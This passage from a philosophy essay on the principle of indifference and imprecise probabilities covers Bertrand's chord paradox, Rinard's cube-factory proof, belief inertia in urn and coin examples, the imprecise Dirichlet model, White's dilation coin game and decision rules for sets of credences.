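Rescaling does more. Let the radius be 1, and let G(r) be the probability that a straw that hits the circle passes within a distance r of its centre. Now draw a smaller circle of radius a around the same centre. The straws that hit it are those that pass within a of the centre, and among these, the proportion that pass within ar is G(ar)/G(a). To an observer of the smaller circle, this is the same question as G(r) was for the larger one, so the answers must agree:

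G(ar) = G(a) × G(r).

Only powers of r satisfy this equation, so G(r) = r^q for some positive number q. The chord is longer than the triangle's side when it passes within 1/2 of the centre, which has probability (1/2)^q. Bertrand's answer of 1/2 corresponds to q = 1, and the answer of 1/4 to q = 2. Choosing the two ends of the chord at random, which gives the answer of 1/3, does not satisfy the equation. With that method G(1/2) is 1/3, so G(1/4) would have to be 1/9, or about 0.11, but it is about 0.16.

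Moving the circle fixes q. If the circle slides a small amount sideways across the straws that lie in one direction, each straw's distance from the centre, measured across the straws, changes by that amount. A narrow band of straws is then at a different distance from the centre. The band must keep its probability because it contains the same straws, and both observers must use the same distribution. Bands of equal width are therefore equally probable at every distance, which makes q equal to 1 and the answer 1/2.

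Jaynes also tested the result. He and a colleague, Charles Tyler, stood and tossed broom straws at a circle five inches across. The lengths of the 128 chords they obtained matched the predicted distribution very closely. Jaynes's explanation is that any other distribution would have to differ between nearby circles, which a precise machine could arrange but a person tossing straws from a standing position could not.

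Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, objects that Jaynes's argument answers a different question. Bertrand asked about a chord of a circle. In Jaynes's argument, one straw supplies a chord to each of several circles, and the solution depends on that link between them. Dropping long lines on the floor is only one way to choose chords, and Bertrand's question did not mention lines that extend beyond the circle.

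To illustrate the objection, suppose we throw a dart at random at a large floor. If it lands inside the circle, we draw the chord that has the dart at its midpoint. The probability that this chord is longer than the triangle's side is 1/4, whatever the circle's position, orientation or size. If we instead draw the chord through the dart in a random direction, the probability is about 0.61, again for every circle. Both methods treat all circles alike. Their answers differ from Jaynes's because each circle gets chords only from the darts that land in it, and a chord drawn for one circle need not count for its neighbours.

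*Failures and uses of Jaynes' principle of transformation groups* (2015), a post on the statistics site R-bloggers, discusses a paper by Drory, who makes a similar suggestion about impaling the straws on darts. Drory concludes that the appeal to symmetry "does not make the problem well-posed".

Shackel also considers being indifferent between methods of selecting a chord. Averaging Bertrand's three answers gives 13/36, or about 0.36, but adding the method with the dart and the random direction raises the average to about 0.42. There are infinitely many methods, and no particular way of spreading probability over them is natural, so the paradox arises again for the methods. Shackel and Rowbottom report in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle* that maximising entropy does no better with the chords and creates a new paradox.

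Shackel's argument for excluding the answer of 1/4 is less successful. He objects that it gives the diameters, taken together, a probability of 0, although they fill the whole disc. But the other two answers also give them a probability of 0. If a chord's distance from the centre is uniformly distributed, the probability that this distance is exactly 0 is 0, and if the chord's two ends are chosen independently, the probability that they are exactly opposite each other is also 0.

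For the cubes, requiring that rescaling make no difference leads to the distribution that gives equal credence to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio. Van Fraassen explored the limits of this distribution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, the approach gives a consistent answer of 1/2 for a square of unknown size. You get that answer, for example, if the side is between 1 and 4 centimetres and you ask whether it is at most 2.

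The original factory has no smallest cube, however. The ranges from 1 to 2 feet, from 1/2 to 1, from 1/4 to 1/2 and so on all cover the same ratio, so they must all get the same credence. There are infinitely many of them, which raises the same problem as the lottery with infinitely many tickets. If you add a minimum size, the answer depends on it. With a minimum side of a tenth of a foot, the probability of a side of at most 1 foot is about 0.77, and with a minimum of a thousandth of a foot it is about 0.91. Length and area now agree, but only after you have added a limit that the problem doesn't state. Jaynes conceded that the wine-and-water problem was even worse, because it leaves so much unstated that he thought no distribution could satisfy all the resulting demands.

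### The more basic quantity

Huemer proposes dividing credence equally at the level that explains the others. On this view, causes come before effects, parts before wholes, and physical states before the mental states that depend on them. Smithson retells two of Huemer's examples in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*.

Someone draws a marble that is red, blue or green, then switches a lamp on if it is red and off if it isn't. If you divide your credence equally between the two states of the lamp, red gets 1/2. If you divide it equally among the three colours, red gets 1/3. The colour causes the state of the lamp, so the colours are the right partition to use, and 1/3 does seem to be the right answer.

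In the other example, scientists have put an artificial brain into one of 4 million possible physical states, of which 100,000 are painful. Dividing your credence equally between pain, pleasure and neither gives pain 1/3, whereas dividing it equally between the physical states gives 1/40. Here too, most people will prefer the more basic list, that of the physical states.

Smithson finds it unclear how the rule would apply to the cubes. An edge is part of a face, which may favour length. But you don't know how the factory works, and if it melts a measured volume of metal and shapes it into a cube, volume comes first and the length is an effect.

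Huemer handles cases in which you don't know what explains what by dividing your credence between the rival explanations. If length, area and volume each have a 1/3 chance of being the quantity that the factory controls, the probability of a side of at most 1 foot is (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8)/3 = 7/24, or about 0.29. But a factory could also control the diagonal of a face. A flat distribution over the diagonal gives 1/2 again, so adding it to the list raises the answer to 11/32, or about 0.34. Whether the diagonal should count separately from length is the same kind of question as the earlier one about the colours of the book.

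The same thing happens when Huemer applies the rule to predictions. For a process with only two possible results, A and B, Huemer takes the chance of A to be more basic than the results and spreads credence evenly over the possible values of that chance, which gives Laplace's rule of succession. This assumes that the chance is stable. To allow for doubt about that, Huemer divides the possibilities into a stable chance and everything else, and shows that enough observations of A will still lead you to expect more of them.

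Smithson answers by dividing "everything else" differently. Suppose you add a third hypothesis, on which the chance is stable for exactly as long as you have been watching and then drops to 0. This fits your observations as well as a stable chance does. If all three hypotheses start with 1/3, and the remaining one gives each result a probability of 1/2, then after ten results of A in a row your credence in another is only about 0.46. Laplace's rule alone gives 0.92. Most people would call the sudden-drop hypothesis contrived and give it less than 1/3, but that is a judgement about plausibility, which equal division at the most basic level was supposed to make unnecessary. *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* itself offers explanatory priority as only a partial solution.

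### Swapping the words

Jason Swanson's *The Principles of Probability* gives a precise version of the idea that your probabilities should not change when a swap of names leaves your information unchanged. Swanson thinks that ordinary probability theory cannot state the principle of indifference rigorously, and builds a formal logic that can. In this logic, your information is a set of sentences in a language with a fixed vocabulary, and a swap rearranges that vocabulary.

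Suppose the vocabulary contains "France", "Great Britain" and "Ireland", and you know only that the man lives in exactly one of them. Any two names can be exchanged, so each country gets 1/3. If the vocabulary contains only "France" and "the British Isles", each gets 1/2. Now suppose it contains all four names, and you also know that the British Isles consist of Great Britain and Ireland. Exchanging "France" and "Great Britain" would produce the claim that the British Isles consist of France and Ireland, which is not what you know. Only "Great Britain" and "Ireland" can still be exchanged, so those two must get the same probability, but France can get any probability.

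So with the full vocabulary, the rule supports White's view that the two lists cannot both be symmetric. But you could treat "the British Isles" as shorthand for "Great Britain or Ireland" and leave it out of the basic vocabulary, in which case France gets 1/3 again. The answer depends on which words are basic and which are defined, a distinction Swanson's book discusses separately.

Wine and water are interchangeable here, so it must be as probable that there is more wine than water as that there is more water than wine. If the ratio of wine to water is between 1/2 and 2, this symmetry allows the lower half of that range, from 1/2 to 5/4, to have any probability from 1/2 to 1. This fits the finding that the lower half has more support than the upper half.

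You cannot swap "side" and "area", because you know that the area is the square of the side, and the swap would make the side the square of the area. You also cannot swap the numbers 1 and 2 without changing the arithmetic. So no rearrangement turns "side 0 to 1" into "side 1 to 2", or one band of area into another. The rule therefore does not require equal credence in the two intervals of length or in the four bands of area, and the contradiction does not arise. Any probability for a side of at most 1 foot satisfies the rule.

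## Can one range of probabilities fit every partition and still allow learning?

Suppose your evidence about the cube factory is symmetric, both between the two intervals of length and among the four bands of area. The vacuous set can respect both symmetries, but it leaves you with almost no opinion about the cubes. Most people who favor representors would prefer a narrower range, perhaps from 0.2 to 0.8, but Rinard proved in 2014 that no narrower range respects both symmetries.

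### Why a narrower range does not fit

"Side 0 to 1" and "area 0 to 1" describe the same cubes, so this proposition is a cell of both partitions. If the cells within each partition have the same spread, then every cell of both partitions must have the same spread as this shared cell. Suppose that spread runs from c to d, with c above 0 and d below 1.

For the two lengths, some member gives "side 0 to 1" the highest value, d, and so gives "side 1 to 2" the value 1 − d. No cell gets less than c, so 1 − d is at least c. Another member gives "side 0 to 1" the lowest value, c, and so gives "side 1 to 2" the value 1 − c. No cell gets more than d, so 1 − c is at most d, which means 1 − d is at most c. Hence 1 − d = c, and the spread must be centred on 1/2, as 0.2 to 0.8 is.

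With the four bands of area, the member that gives "area 0 to 1" the value d leaves 1 − d, which is c, for the other three bands together. But each of those bands must get at least c, so together they must get at least 3c, which is more than c. For example, with a spread from 0.2 to 0.8, a member that gives one band 0.8 leaves 0.2 for three bands that must total at least 0.6.

Leaving out the ends of the range does not help. If no member gives a band exactly 0.8, some member still gives it 0.79, which leaves 0.21 for three bands that each need more than 0.2. A spread that includes 0.8 but not 0.2 does not fit even the two lengths, because a member that gives one length 0.8 must give the other 0.2. Rinard also considers a spread with only two values, 1/4 and 1/2, the answers that equal division gave. A member that gives the short side 1/2 leaves 1/2 for the other three bands, which together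 need at least 3/4. The argument depends only on the lowest and highest values in the spread.

Keynes's countries give the same result with fewer cells. If France and the British Isles have the same spread, and France, Great Britain and Ireland also share that spread, then the probability function in the set that gives France the highest probability leaves only c for Great Britain and Ireland together. Each must have at least c, so c must be 0.

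Joyce's Symmetry principle requires a symmetric set for each partition, and a symmetric set always gives the cells the same spread. The proof shows that if you have no more reason to believe one length than the other or one band of area than another, you can't keep Symmetry and still avoid spreads that reach 0 or 1, contrary to Joyce's suggestion. Rinard concludes that the cube factory is extremely hard for sets and single functions alike, and so gives no reason to prefer sets. This conclusion is fair if the vacuous set is unacceptable, but the proof does not rule that set out.

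A narrower set can treat the propositions in one partition alike, but it then favors one proposition in the other. For example, the set of four probability functions that each give one band of area 0.4 and the other three 0.2 each is symmetric over the bands. But every function in the set gives "side 1 to 2" either 0.6 or 0.8, so someone who claimed to know nothing about the cubes now thinks their sides are probably between 1 and 2.

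The reverse happens if you start with length. Suppose two members give the short side probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and each divides the rest evenly over the other three area bands. Each of those bands then gets 0.2 from the first member and about 0.13 from the second, so both members make "area 0 to 1" at least twice as probable as any other band.

### Only the vacuous set fits everything

De Cooman and Miranda reach a similar conclusion without choosing particular partitions. They consider every transformation of the possibilities, including those that merge several into one, such as combining the three upper bands of area into the single interval "side 1 to 2". They prove that only the vacuous set is weakly invariant under all these transformations.

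Suppose you accept a gamble that would lose money if some possibility, x, were true. The transformation that sends every possibility to x turns it into a gamble that pays in every case what the original pays in x. Weak invariance requires you to accept this gamble too, but it is a certain loss, so its expected value is negative under every probability function. You can therefore accept only gambles that cannot lose money, and only the vacuous set is that restrictive.

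The same result follows from considering the representor's members. The transformation moves all of a member's probability to x, so the representor must contain a function that is certain of x, and likewise for every other possibility. De Cooman and Miranda assume that any mixture of members is also a member, and if there are finitely many possibilities, the mixtures of these functions include every probability function. Strong invariance under all transformations is impossible, because each member would have to be certain of x and also of every other possibility.

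De Cooman and Miranda offer the result as an improved version of Laplace's principle. If you are completely ignorant, you have no reason to prefer one gamble to another unless the first pays at least as much whatever happens. They show that this is equivalent to Walley's two principles taken together. Under this severe rule, you have no reason to accept a gamble that wins $1,000,000 if the area falls in any of three bands and loses one cent if it falls in the fourth. They find the rule reasonable for complete ignorance, but a reader who would take the gamble has grounds for denying that the cube factory is a case of complete ignorance.

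### An urn that teaches nothing

The vacuous set can also stop you from learning. Rinard's example, which Eva also discusses, is an urn in which either all the marbles are green or one in ten is. With no evidence about which, your spread for "all green" runs from 0 to 1. You draw a marble at random, see that it is green and put it back.

If a member gives "all green" the probability p, its odds are p to 1 − p. A green draw is ten times as likely if all the marbles are green, so it multiplies those odds by 10. A member that starts at 0.1 goes from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 10 to 9, a probability of about 0.53.

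A green draw raises every member's probability except those at 0 and 1, but the spread stays the same. For any value strictly between 0 and 1, some member started with a tenth of the corresponding odds and now has that value. After two draws, the member that started with a hundredth of the odds has that value, and so on for any number of draws. Rinard imagines four billion draws, all green. By then you should be practically certain that the whole urn is green, yet your spread still runs from 0 to 1, a problem known as inertia. Excluding 0 and 1 doesn't help, since the remaining members still come as close to 0 as you like.

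| Starting spread for "all green" | After 1 green draw | After 2 | After 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.53 to 0.99 | 0.92 to 0.999 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.00001 to 0.99999 | 0.0001 to nearly 1 | 0.001 to nearly 1 | 0.91 to nearly 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the same result for any two rival hypotheses, whatever probabilities they give to the evidence, as long as the evidence is possible under both. A single red marble would change your mind at once, because it would rule out "all green". Eva's rule let a green marble make a difference only because the ranking already contained a comparison that the vacuous set lacks.

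Walley knew about inertia and was not troubled by it. He called vacuous models "rather trivial", thought that this suited complete ignorance, and did not expect them to be of much use in practice. But in Rinard's urn you know that the draws are random and how probable green is on each hypothesis, so you are not completely ignorant. You lack only an opinion about which hypothesis is true, and it is hard to believe that this should make four billion marbles irrelevant.

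Rinard has another objection to spreads that reach the extremes. If you are certain that one urn holds only green marbles and know nothing about the colours in a second, you should be more confident of drawing green from the first. If that requires every member of the spread to agree, no member can give green from the second urn a probability of 1. Rinard's next example also rules out a spread that comes as close to 1 as you like without reaching it. You should be more confident of drawing green from an urn with a million marbles, all green but one, than from the unknown urn. By the same requirement, every member must give green from the unknown urn a probability below 0.999999.

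This argument assumes that you are more confident in one proposition than another only if all the members agree. Rinard thinks no other reading will save the widest spreads, but does not defend that claim. Still, someone who keeps the widest spreads has to say that you have no view about which urn is more likely to give you a green marble, which few people would accept.

### From one coin to almost everything

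Joyce accepted inertia for a coin of unknown bias, arguing that if you know nothing about the bias, you also know nothing about how the results of tosses should change your opinion. For people unwilling to accept this, Joyce mentioned a repair that requires each credence function in the set to give some probability to every stretch of possible biases and to start with a credence in heads between limits such as 0.1 and 0.9.

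Vallinder proved that the repair does not work. The proof uses a family of members, each described by two numbers. One is the member's starting credence in heads, t. The other is its strength, s, which measures how firmly it holds that opinion. A member of strength s behaves as if it had already seen s tosses, a share t of them heads. After h heads in n tosses, its credence in heads on the next toss is

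(h + st) / (n + s).

Laplace's rule of succession is the case where t is 1/2 and s is 2.

Suppose that 1,000 tosses give 500 heads. A member with a starting credence of 0.83 and a strength of 10,000 now has a credence of (500 + 8,300) / 11,000, or 0.8. A member with a starting credence of about 0.8904 and a strength of 1,000,000 now has a credence of 0.89. For every value between 0.1 and 0.9, some member has that credence after the tosses, so the spread is no narrower than before, however many tosses you see. It can even widen, because after 1,000 heads in a row, weak members are close to 1 while some very strong ones are still near 0.1.

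Each of these credence functions would come close to the coin's true chance of heads after enough tosses. But after any given number of tosses, some functions in the set are so resistant to evidence that they have hardly changed. So a person with the whole set never comes close to the true chance, even though a person with any one of these functions eventually would.

Vallinder then argues that the problem extends beyond the coin. On Joyce's standard, your credence in every unsettled proposition starts with a spread from 0 to 1, and there are few ways to narrow it. You could learn that the proposition is true, or learn its chance, but you can't work out the chance from observed frequencies, as the coin case shows. To infer the chance of heads from the coin's symmetrical shape, you would have to know that its size and the time of day make no difference. That knowledge comes from physics, but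 your credence in any physical theory would also have a spread from 0 to 1. You also can't rely on experts until you have some reason to think they are experts.

Vallinder concludes that on Joyce's view, your spread for a proposition will run from 0 to 1 unless your evidence entails the proposition or its negation. You could still make a few comparisons, such as judging four heads in a row more likely than five. But you could not be more confident that the sun will rise tomorrow than that it won't.

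The argument works against the permissive standard for choosing members of the set. A defender of imprecise credences can adopt a stricter standard on which some starting sets are more rational than others, just as many defenders of sharp credences do for starting functions. Vallinder replies that anyone who adopts a stricter standard still has to show that none of the sets it permits is inert.

Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, raises another worry, that inertia can make your opinion depend on whether you thought of a hypothesis before or after you got the evidence. Two people with the same evidence and the same hypotheses could then disagree because they got the evidence and thought of the hypotheses in a different order.

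### Limiting how stubborn the members are

Walley had a remedy for the coin, the imprecise Dirichlet model. It uses the same kind of members that Vallinder used, but all of them have the same strength, s. Their starting credences can be anything between 0 and 1, so before any tosses the spread for heads still runs from 0 to 1. After h heads in n tosses, it runs from

h / (n + s) to (h + s) / (n + s).

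With s = 2, six heads in ten tosses give a range from 6/12 to 8/12, or 0.5 to 0.67. Laplace's rule gives 7/12, the midpoint. The width of the range is s / (n + s), where n is the number of tosses, so it shrinks towards 0 as n grows.

| Strength s | Before any tosses | 6 heads in 10 | 600 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.55 to 0.64 | 0.599 to 0.600 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.599 to 0.601 |
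| 10 | 0 to 1 | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.594 to 0.604 |

Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, explains why this succeeds where Joyce's repair fails. Inertia about the coin comes from members that barely respond to evidence, whatever their starting credences. Setting a maximum strength is enough to prevent it, and excluding starting credences near 0 or 1 is neither enough nor necessary. Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio between a member's imaginary heads and tails instead. But that ratio fixes only the starting credence, so very strong members remain and inertia should return.

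The model also works well with rival partitions. It allows any number of categories, and its bounds for red depend only on how many red things you have seen, how many things you have seen in all, and s, not on how many other colours you list. Bradley applies this to a factory whose boxes vary in size. Suppose six of the first ten boxes have sides of at most 1 metre. The probability that the next one does too ranges from 0.5 to 0.67, whether you sort the boxes into two intervals of length or four bands of area. No single probability function is consistent in this way across all partitions.

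In the original factory, however, all the cubes are the same size, so you can learn the size of them all by measuring one. Until then, the model gives only the range from 0 to 1.

The model allows learning because it represents only partial ignorance. It assumes that the order of the tosses does not matter, and it restricts the probabilities of combinations of tosses. A member with starting credence t gives "one head and one tail in the first two tosses" the probability 2st(1 − t) / (s + 1). If s is 2, this is never more than 1/3. Before seeing any tosses, you are therefore at least twice as confident that the first two will match as that they will differ, though nothing you know about the coin supports this.

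Choosing s is also difficult. A common method is to choose it so that the first observation halves the width of the spread, which for a coin means s = 1. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) uses a version of this method for a different statistical problem and calls the choice subjective. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) found s = 2 a very poor choice for its own example, because the estimates fell much too quickly towards zero when one kind of failure had not yet occurred in the data. It therefore uses a range of values for s. Bradley thinks that s reflects how cautious a person is, and that reason alone need not settle it. If so, two people with the same evidence may both be rational with different spreads, and it becomes harder to object when someone chooses a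 sharp credence on the same basis.

### When observations can be wrong

The imprecise Dirichlet model does not allow learning in Rinard's urn case, because the credence in each hypothesis ranges from 0 to 1 and the evidence is possible under both. The model does allow learning about the coin, because one tail proves that the coin does not always land heads. Piatti and colleagues showed how much this learning depends on such proof.

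They studied the sets of probabilities Walley called near-ignorance priors, such as the imprecise Dirichlet model, which give some propositions the widest possible spread and others a narrower one. They proved that if your data could have occurred whatever the true chances are, any proposition that starts with the widest possible spread still has it after you learn the data. This condition holds whenever every observation has some probability of being mistaken.

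One example is a medical test that is occasionally wrong. Its results are your only evidence about how likely the next person is to have a disease. Suppose you test 100 people and every result is negative. If the test were perfect, the model with s = 2 would give a range from 0 to 2/102, or about 0.02. If the test is wrong 1% of the time, the range is 0 to 1.

The reason is the same as in the urn. A negative result is 99 times as likely from a healthy person as from an ill one, so a hundred of them favour "nobody is ill" over "everybody is ill" by a factor of 99^100, a number with 200 digits. But the set contains probability functions that start with "everybody is ill" so close to certain that even this evidence barely lowers its probability. On those functions, all 100 results are almost certainly mistakes. With a perfect test, one negative result would refute "everybody is ill".

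Someone with a single flat distribution would have a credence of about 0.0098 that the next person is ill with the perfect test, and 0.0099 with the imperfect one. People with single functions can therefore ignore small errors, but people with near-ignorance priors can't ignore errors of any size. Piatti and colleagues conclude that such priors are doubtful for real statistical work, where some error is nearly always possible. This objection is stronger than the urn case because it applies to the model that was supposed to allow learning.

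### Stopping just short of 0 and 1

You can allow learning by leaving out the nearly certain members as well. If no member starts below 0.01 or above 0.99, and none is too resistant to evidence, enough test results will move them all. But the range then stops short of 0 and 1, so by Rinard's proof you can no longer treat every partition alike.

The loss can be small. Suppose your representor for the cube factory contains every function that gives each band of area at least 0.01. Each band then has a spread from 0.01 to 0.97, and so does "side 0 to 1". The spread for "side 1 to 2" runs from 0.03 to 0.99. The two ranges of length are incomparable, as they should be if you favour neither, and their spreads are nearly the same. A lower minimum brings the spreads closer still, and it slows learning less than one might expect. In Rinard's urn, a member of the representor that starts at one in a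 million reaches 1/2 after only six green draws. With weaker evidence it would take longer but still reach 1/2.

You still have to choose which partition the minimum applies to. If you require a probability of at least 0.01 for each of a hundred bands, the minimums add up to 1, so every member of the set gives each band exactly 0.01. This is the principle of indifference again, and it still depends on whether the bands divide length or area. To avoid this, you have to set the minimum far below one divided by the number of bands, and choose how far below.

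Rinard does not think that exact limits can be justified, and suggests in the 2013 paper that we read a range such as 0.00001 to 0.99999 more modestly. On this reading, the range rules out every number outside it as your credence but leaves open the status of the numbers inside. Several ranges can then accurately describe the same person, some more informatively than others. Because such a description is incomplete, conditionalising on it gives only outer limits for your new opinion.

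### Changing how opinions respond to evidence

One could also keep the vacuous set and change the rule for updating. Vallinder discusses a rule that drops any member that assigned the evidence a probability below some threshold and conditionalises the rest. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and you draw a green marble from Rinard's urn. Members that assigned "all green" a probability below about 0.22 drop out, and the updated probabilities of "all green" run from 0.74 to 1.

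But long or detailed evidence is improbable on every hypothesis. If a coin has some fixed but unknown chance of heads, no member assigns the exact sequence "heads, tails" a probability above 1/4. If the threshold is 0.3, learning that sequence would remove every member and leave you with no opinion. Vallinder adds that the order in which you learn two things can affect your final credences, and that dropping members goes beyond the evidence, which Joyce wanted to avoid.

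A relative threshold solves the first problem. You keep the members that gave the evidence at least a certain fraction of the highest probability any member gave it, so some members always remain. But the result can depend on how you divide up the evidence. Suppose the fraction is one tenth. In the urn example, the lowest probability any member gives green is 1/10, from the member that is certain the urn is mixed, and the highest is 1, so a single green draw removes no members. If you update after every draw, the spread stays at 0 to 1 forever. If you learn about two green draws together, you drop every member that gave "all green" less than about 0.09, and the spread becomes 0.91 to 1. With a rule like this, you must always go back to the original set and use all the evidence at once.

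In *Ambiguity coherence and performance*, Radzvilas discusses Alpha Cut, a recent rule that avoids some of the main criticisms of the usual way of updating sets of probabilities.

Another proposal keeps the whole range of probabilities but ranks the judgements within it. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, you might be more confident that the probability of heads is between 0.48 and 0.52 than that it is above 0.6, even though some probability functions in the range still favour the second claim. Vallinder finds this promising but thinks it needs more detail before anyone can assess it.

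The philosopher Henry Kyburg's theory avoids the problem by deriving ranges of probability from what you know about frequencies, instead of starting from a set of prior functions. Most large samples resemble the population they come from, so a large sample can support a narrow range without any earlier opinion about the population. *Evidentialism inertia and imprecise probability* (2024) argues that the theory avoids inertia in a very wide variety of circumstances and is compatible with letting evidence alone determine opinion. The paper still recommends the usual method of updating sets in many cases, because the calculations are easier.

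## Does the difference show in updating and in choice?

A representor can fail because its spread stays wide whatever you learn. The reverse can also happen. Its members may all agree on a credence, then disagree widely once you learn the answer to some question, whatever that answer is. This is called dilation. The marble under your waving hand was a small example, and White's main example is a game with a coin.

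### The coin game

You have no idea whether some proposition p is true, but you know that a friend knows. The friend takes a fair coin and writes "p" on one side and "not p" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. The friend paints over the heads and tails markings so that you can't tell which side is which, then tosses the coin. It lands with "p" facing up.

Someone who favours spreads seems to be committed to five claims:

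- Before the toss, your credence in p has a wide spread.
- Before the toss, your credence in heads is exactly 1/2, because you know that the coin is fair.
- Seeing "p" does not change your credence in p, because a fair toss decided which side would show.
- Seeing "p" does not change your credence in heads, because you can't tell which side is heads.
- Once you have seen "p", your credences in heads and in p are the same, because you know that the coin landed heads exactly when p is true.

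These claims are inconsistent. The last three imply that before the toss your credence in p must equal your credence in heads, so the first can't be a wide spread while the second is exactly 1/2. White rejects the claim that your credence in p is a wide spread. If it is 1/2 instead, the other four claims are consistent, and seeing the coin changes neither credence.

Conditionalising each member gives a different result. Take a member that gives p a probability of 0.3 and, since the coin is fair, treats the toss as independent of p:

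| Case | Probability | Side that shows |
|---|---|---|
| p is true, heads | 0.15 | "p" |
| p is true, tails | 0.15 | "not p" |
| p is false, heads | 0.35 | "not p" |
| p is false, tails | 0.35 | "p" |

The coin shows "p" with probability 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.5. Given that it does, the probability of heads is 0.15/0.5 = 0.3. Given that it shows "not p", the probability of heads is 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. The probability of p is 0.3 either way.

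In general, if a member gives p the probability r, the coin shows "p" with probability r/2 + (1 − r)/2 = 1/2. "Heads, and the coin shows 'p'" has probability r/2. So seeing "p" changes the member's probability of heads from 1/2 to r, and seeing "not p" changes it to 1 − r. If your spread for p runs from 0.2 to 0.8, your credence in heads starts at 1/2 and then spreads to 0.2 to 0.8, whichever side comes up. So the claim that seeing "p" leaves your credence in heads unchanged is false.

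### Should the word on the coin matter?

White finds this hard to believe, because you still know that the coin is fair and have seen only a word on a painted surface.

Joyce replied in 2010 that a known chance fixes your credence only while you have no other information about the outcome, and that the word on the coin can be such information. If you were certain of p, seeing "p" would make you certain of heads, and if you were 90% confident of p, it should make you 90% confident of heads. Joyce therefore keeps the spread of credences in p and the known chance of heads, but denies that your credence in heads should stay at 1/2. Once you see "p", the coin landed heads if and only if p is true, and you have very little evidence about p.

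The two cases still differ, because someone who is 90% confident of p can say which way the word should move them, while someone with a wide spread of credences can't. White's intuition is that evidence you can't read in either direction should leave you at 1/2. Joyce's side can answer that not knowing which way the evidence points is different from knowing that it is irrelevant.

Hart and Titelbaum also accept dilation, but they deny that our surprise counts against it. When you see "p", you learn that heads and p are either both true or both false, and learning this kind of thing gives surprising results with sharp credences too. In the example of the two medical-style tests, learning only that they agreed could move a credence from 0.8 to 0.97 or to 0.31.

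Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, think that the puzzle relies on an ambiguity about independence. Two events are independent, in the usual sense, if the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities. If every member makes two events independent, learning about one leaves the spread of the other unchanged, so dilation cannot happen. They measure departure from independence by dividing the probability of both events by the product of their separate probabilities. For "heads" and "the coin shows 'p'", the ratio is (r/2)/(1/4), or 2r. This is 0.6 for the member in the table. It equals 1, which means the events are independent, only if r is 1/2.

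The toss and the side that shows are both independent of p. But heads is independent of the side that shows only for members that give p exactly 1/2. So anyone who has a spread for p allows that the side that shows may bear on heads, and can't claim that their credence in heads stays the same when they see it. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, found errors in some of Pedersen and Wheeler's general results. Those errors don't affect the point about the coin, which uses only the definition of independence.

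I find these replies convincing as a defence of the arithmetic, but they do less to show that anyone would want the resulting opinion.

### Foreseeing your later opinion

Van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, on which you should trust the opinions you expect to have later. If you are sure that tomorrow, with more evidence and a clear head, you will have a credence of 0.7 in rain, you should have that credence now. In the coin game, you know before the toss that your spread for heads will run from 0.2 to 0.8 afterwards. White argues that Reflection therefore requires you to have that spread already, which contradicts the known chance of heads.

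Joyce's reply depends on the difference between a spread and a whole representor. The two later states have the same spread for heads but are different representors. A member that gives p a probability of 0.3 gives heads 0.3 after "p" and 0.7 after "not p". In advance, it gives each of these results probability 1/2, so its expected later probability for heads is 1/2, the same as its current one. Every member satisfies Reflection in this way. Joyce accepts that you can foresee the spread but denies that trusting your later self means adopting that spread now.

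That seems right for belief, but a critic can still say that what you are willing to bet will depend on the spread, and that you can foresee this too.

### A million coins

White also imagines the game with a million coins. Suppose each coin has its own obscure proposition, your spread for each proposition runs from 0.2 to 0.8, and your representor allows every combination of these values, with the propositions independent of one another. Before you look, every member of your representor assigns a probability very close to 1 to the claim that between 49% and 51% of the coins landed heads.

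Now you read all million words. Some member happened to give 0.8 to every proposition whose coin shows "p" and 0.2 to every proposition whose coin shows "not p". That member gives each coin a 0.8 probability of heads, and is practically certain that about 800,000 of them landed heads. Another member is equally certain that about 200,000 did. What you read gives you no reason to drop either member, because every member gave every possible sequence of words the same probability. Before reading them, you were almost sure that about half of the million fair coins had landed heads, and you lost that opinion by reading a list of words you know nothing about.

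This is much harder to accept than the single coin. A defender could require each member to give all the propositions the same probability. A member that gives them all 0.8 then expects heads on 80% of the coins that show "p" and on 20% of the rest, which is still half of the coins overall. But it is hard to see why a rule about rational opinion should depend on which of two contradictory claims your friend happens to call "p". The requirement would have to come from a rule about the representor as a whole, of the kind Moss recommends.

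Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, consider avoiding dilation by changing the updating rule or by excluding the representors that dilate. Both cause problems in the coin game. If you see "p" and keep your credence in heads at 1/2, your credence in p must also become 1/2, since you know that the coin landed heads if and only if p is true. Your credence in p also becomes 1/2 if you see "not p". You could then get rid of any spread by asking a friend to toss a coin. If you instead exclude the representors that dilate, and the coin is fair and independent of p, the only ones left are those whose members all give p the same value. A friend could play the game with almost any proposition, so this would rule out almost all spreads.

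According to Pedersen and Wheeler, Kyburg avoided dilation by always using the most precise estimate available, which puts the theory in conflict with conditionalisation. Giving up sets of probabilities may not avoid the problem, since Eva and Stern found a similar loss of opinion in people who only compare propositions.

### Rules for betting

With a single credence, you accept a bet if its expected value is positive. With a representor, the expected value can be positive for some members but not for others, and there are two simple rules for such cases. On the liberal rule, you may accept the bet if its expected value is positive for at least one member, and refuse it if its expected value is negative for at least one member. On the conservative rule, you should accept only if the expected value is not negative for any member.

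Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* sets out five of the generalisations that cover choices among more than two options. One example is enough to distinguish the three needed here. Suppose your spread for A runs from 0.3 to 0.7, and you can choose a ticket that pays $100 if A is true, a ticket that pays $100 if A is false, or $45 for certain.

- *E-admissibility* permits an option if some member ranks it best. It permits either ticket but not the $45, because every member values one of the tickets at $50 or more.
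- *Maximality* permits an option unless some single rival is better according to every member. It permits all three, since each ticket is worth only $30 to some member.
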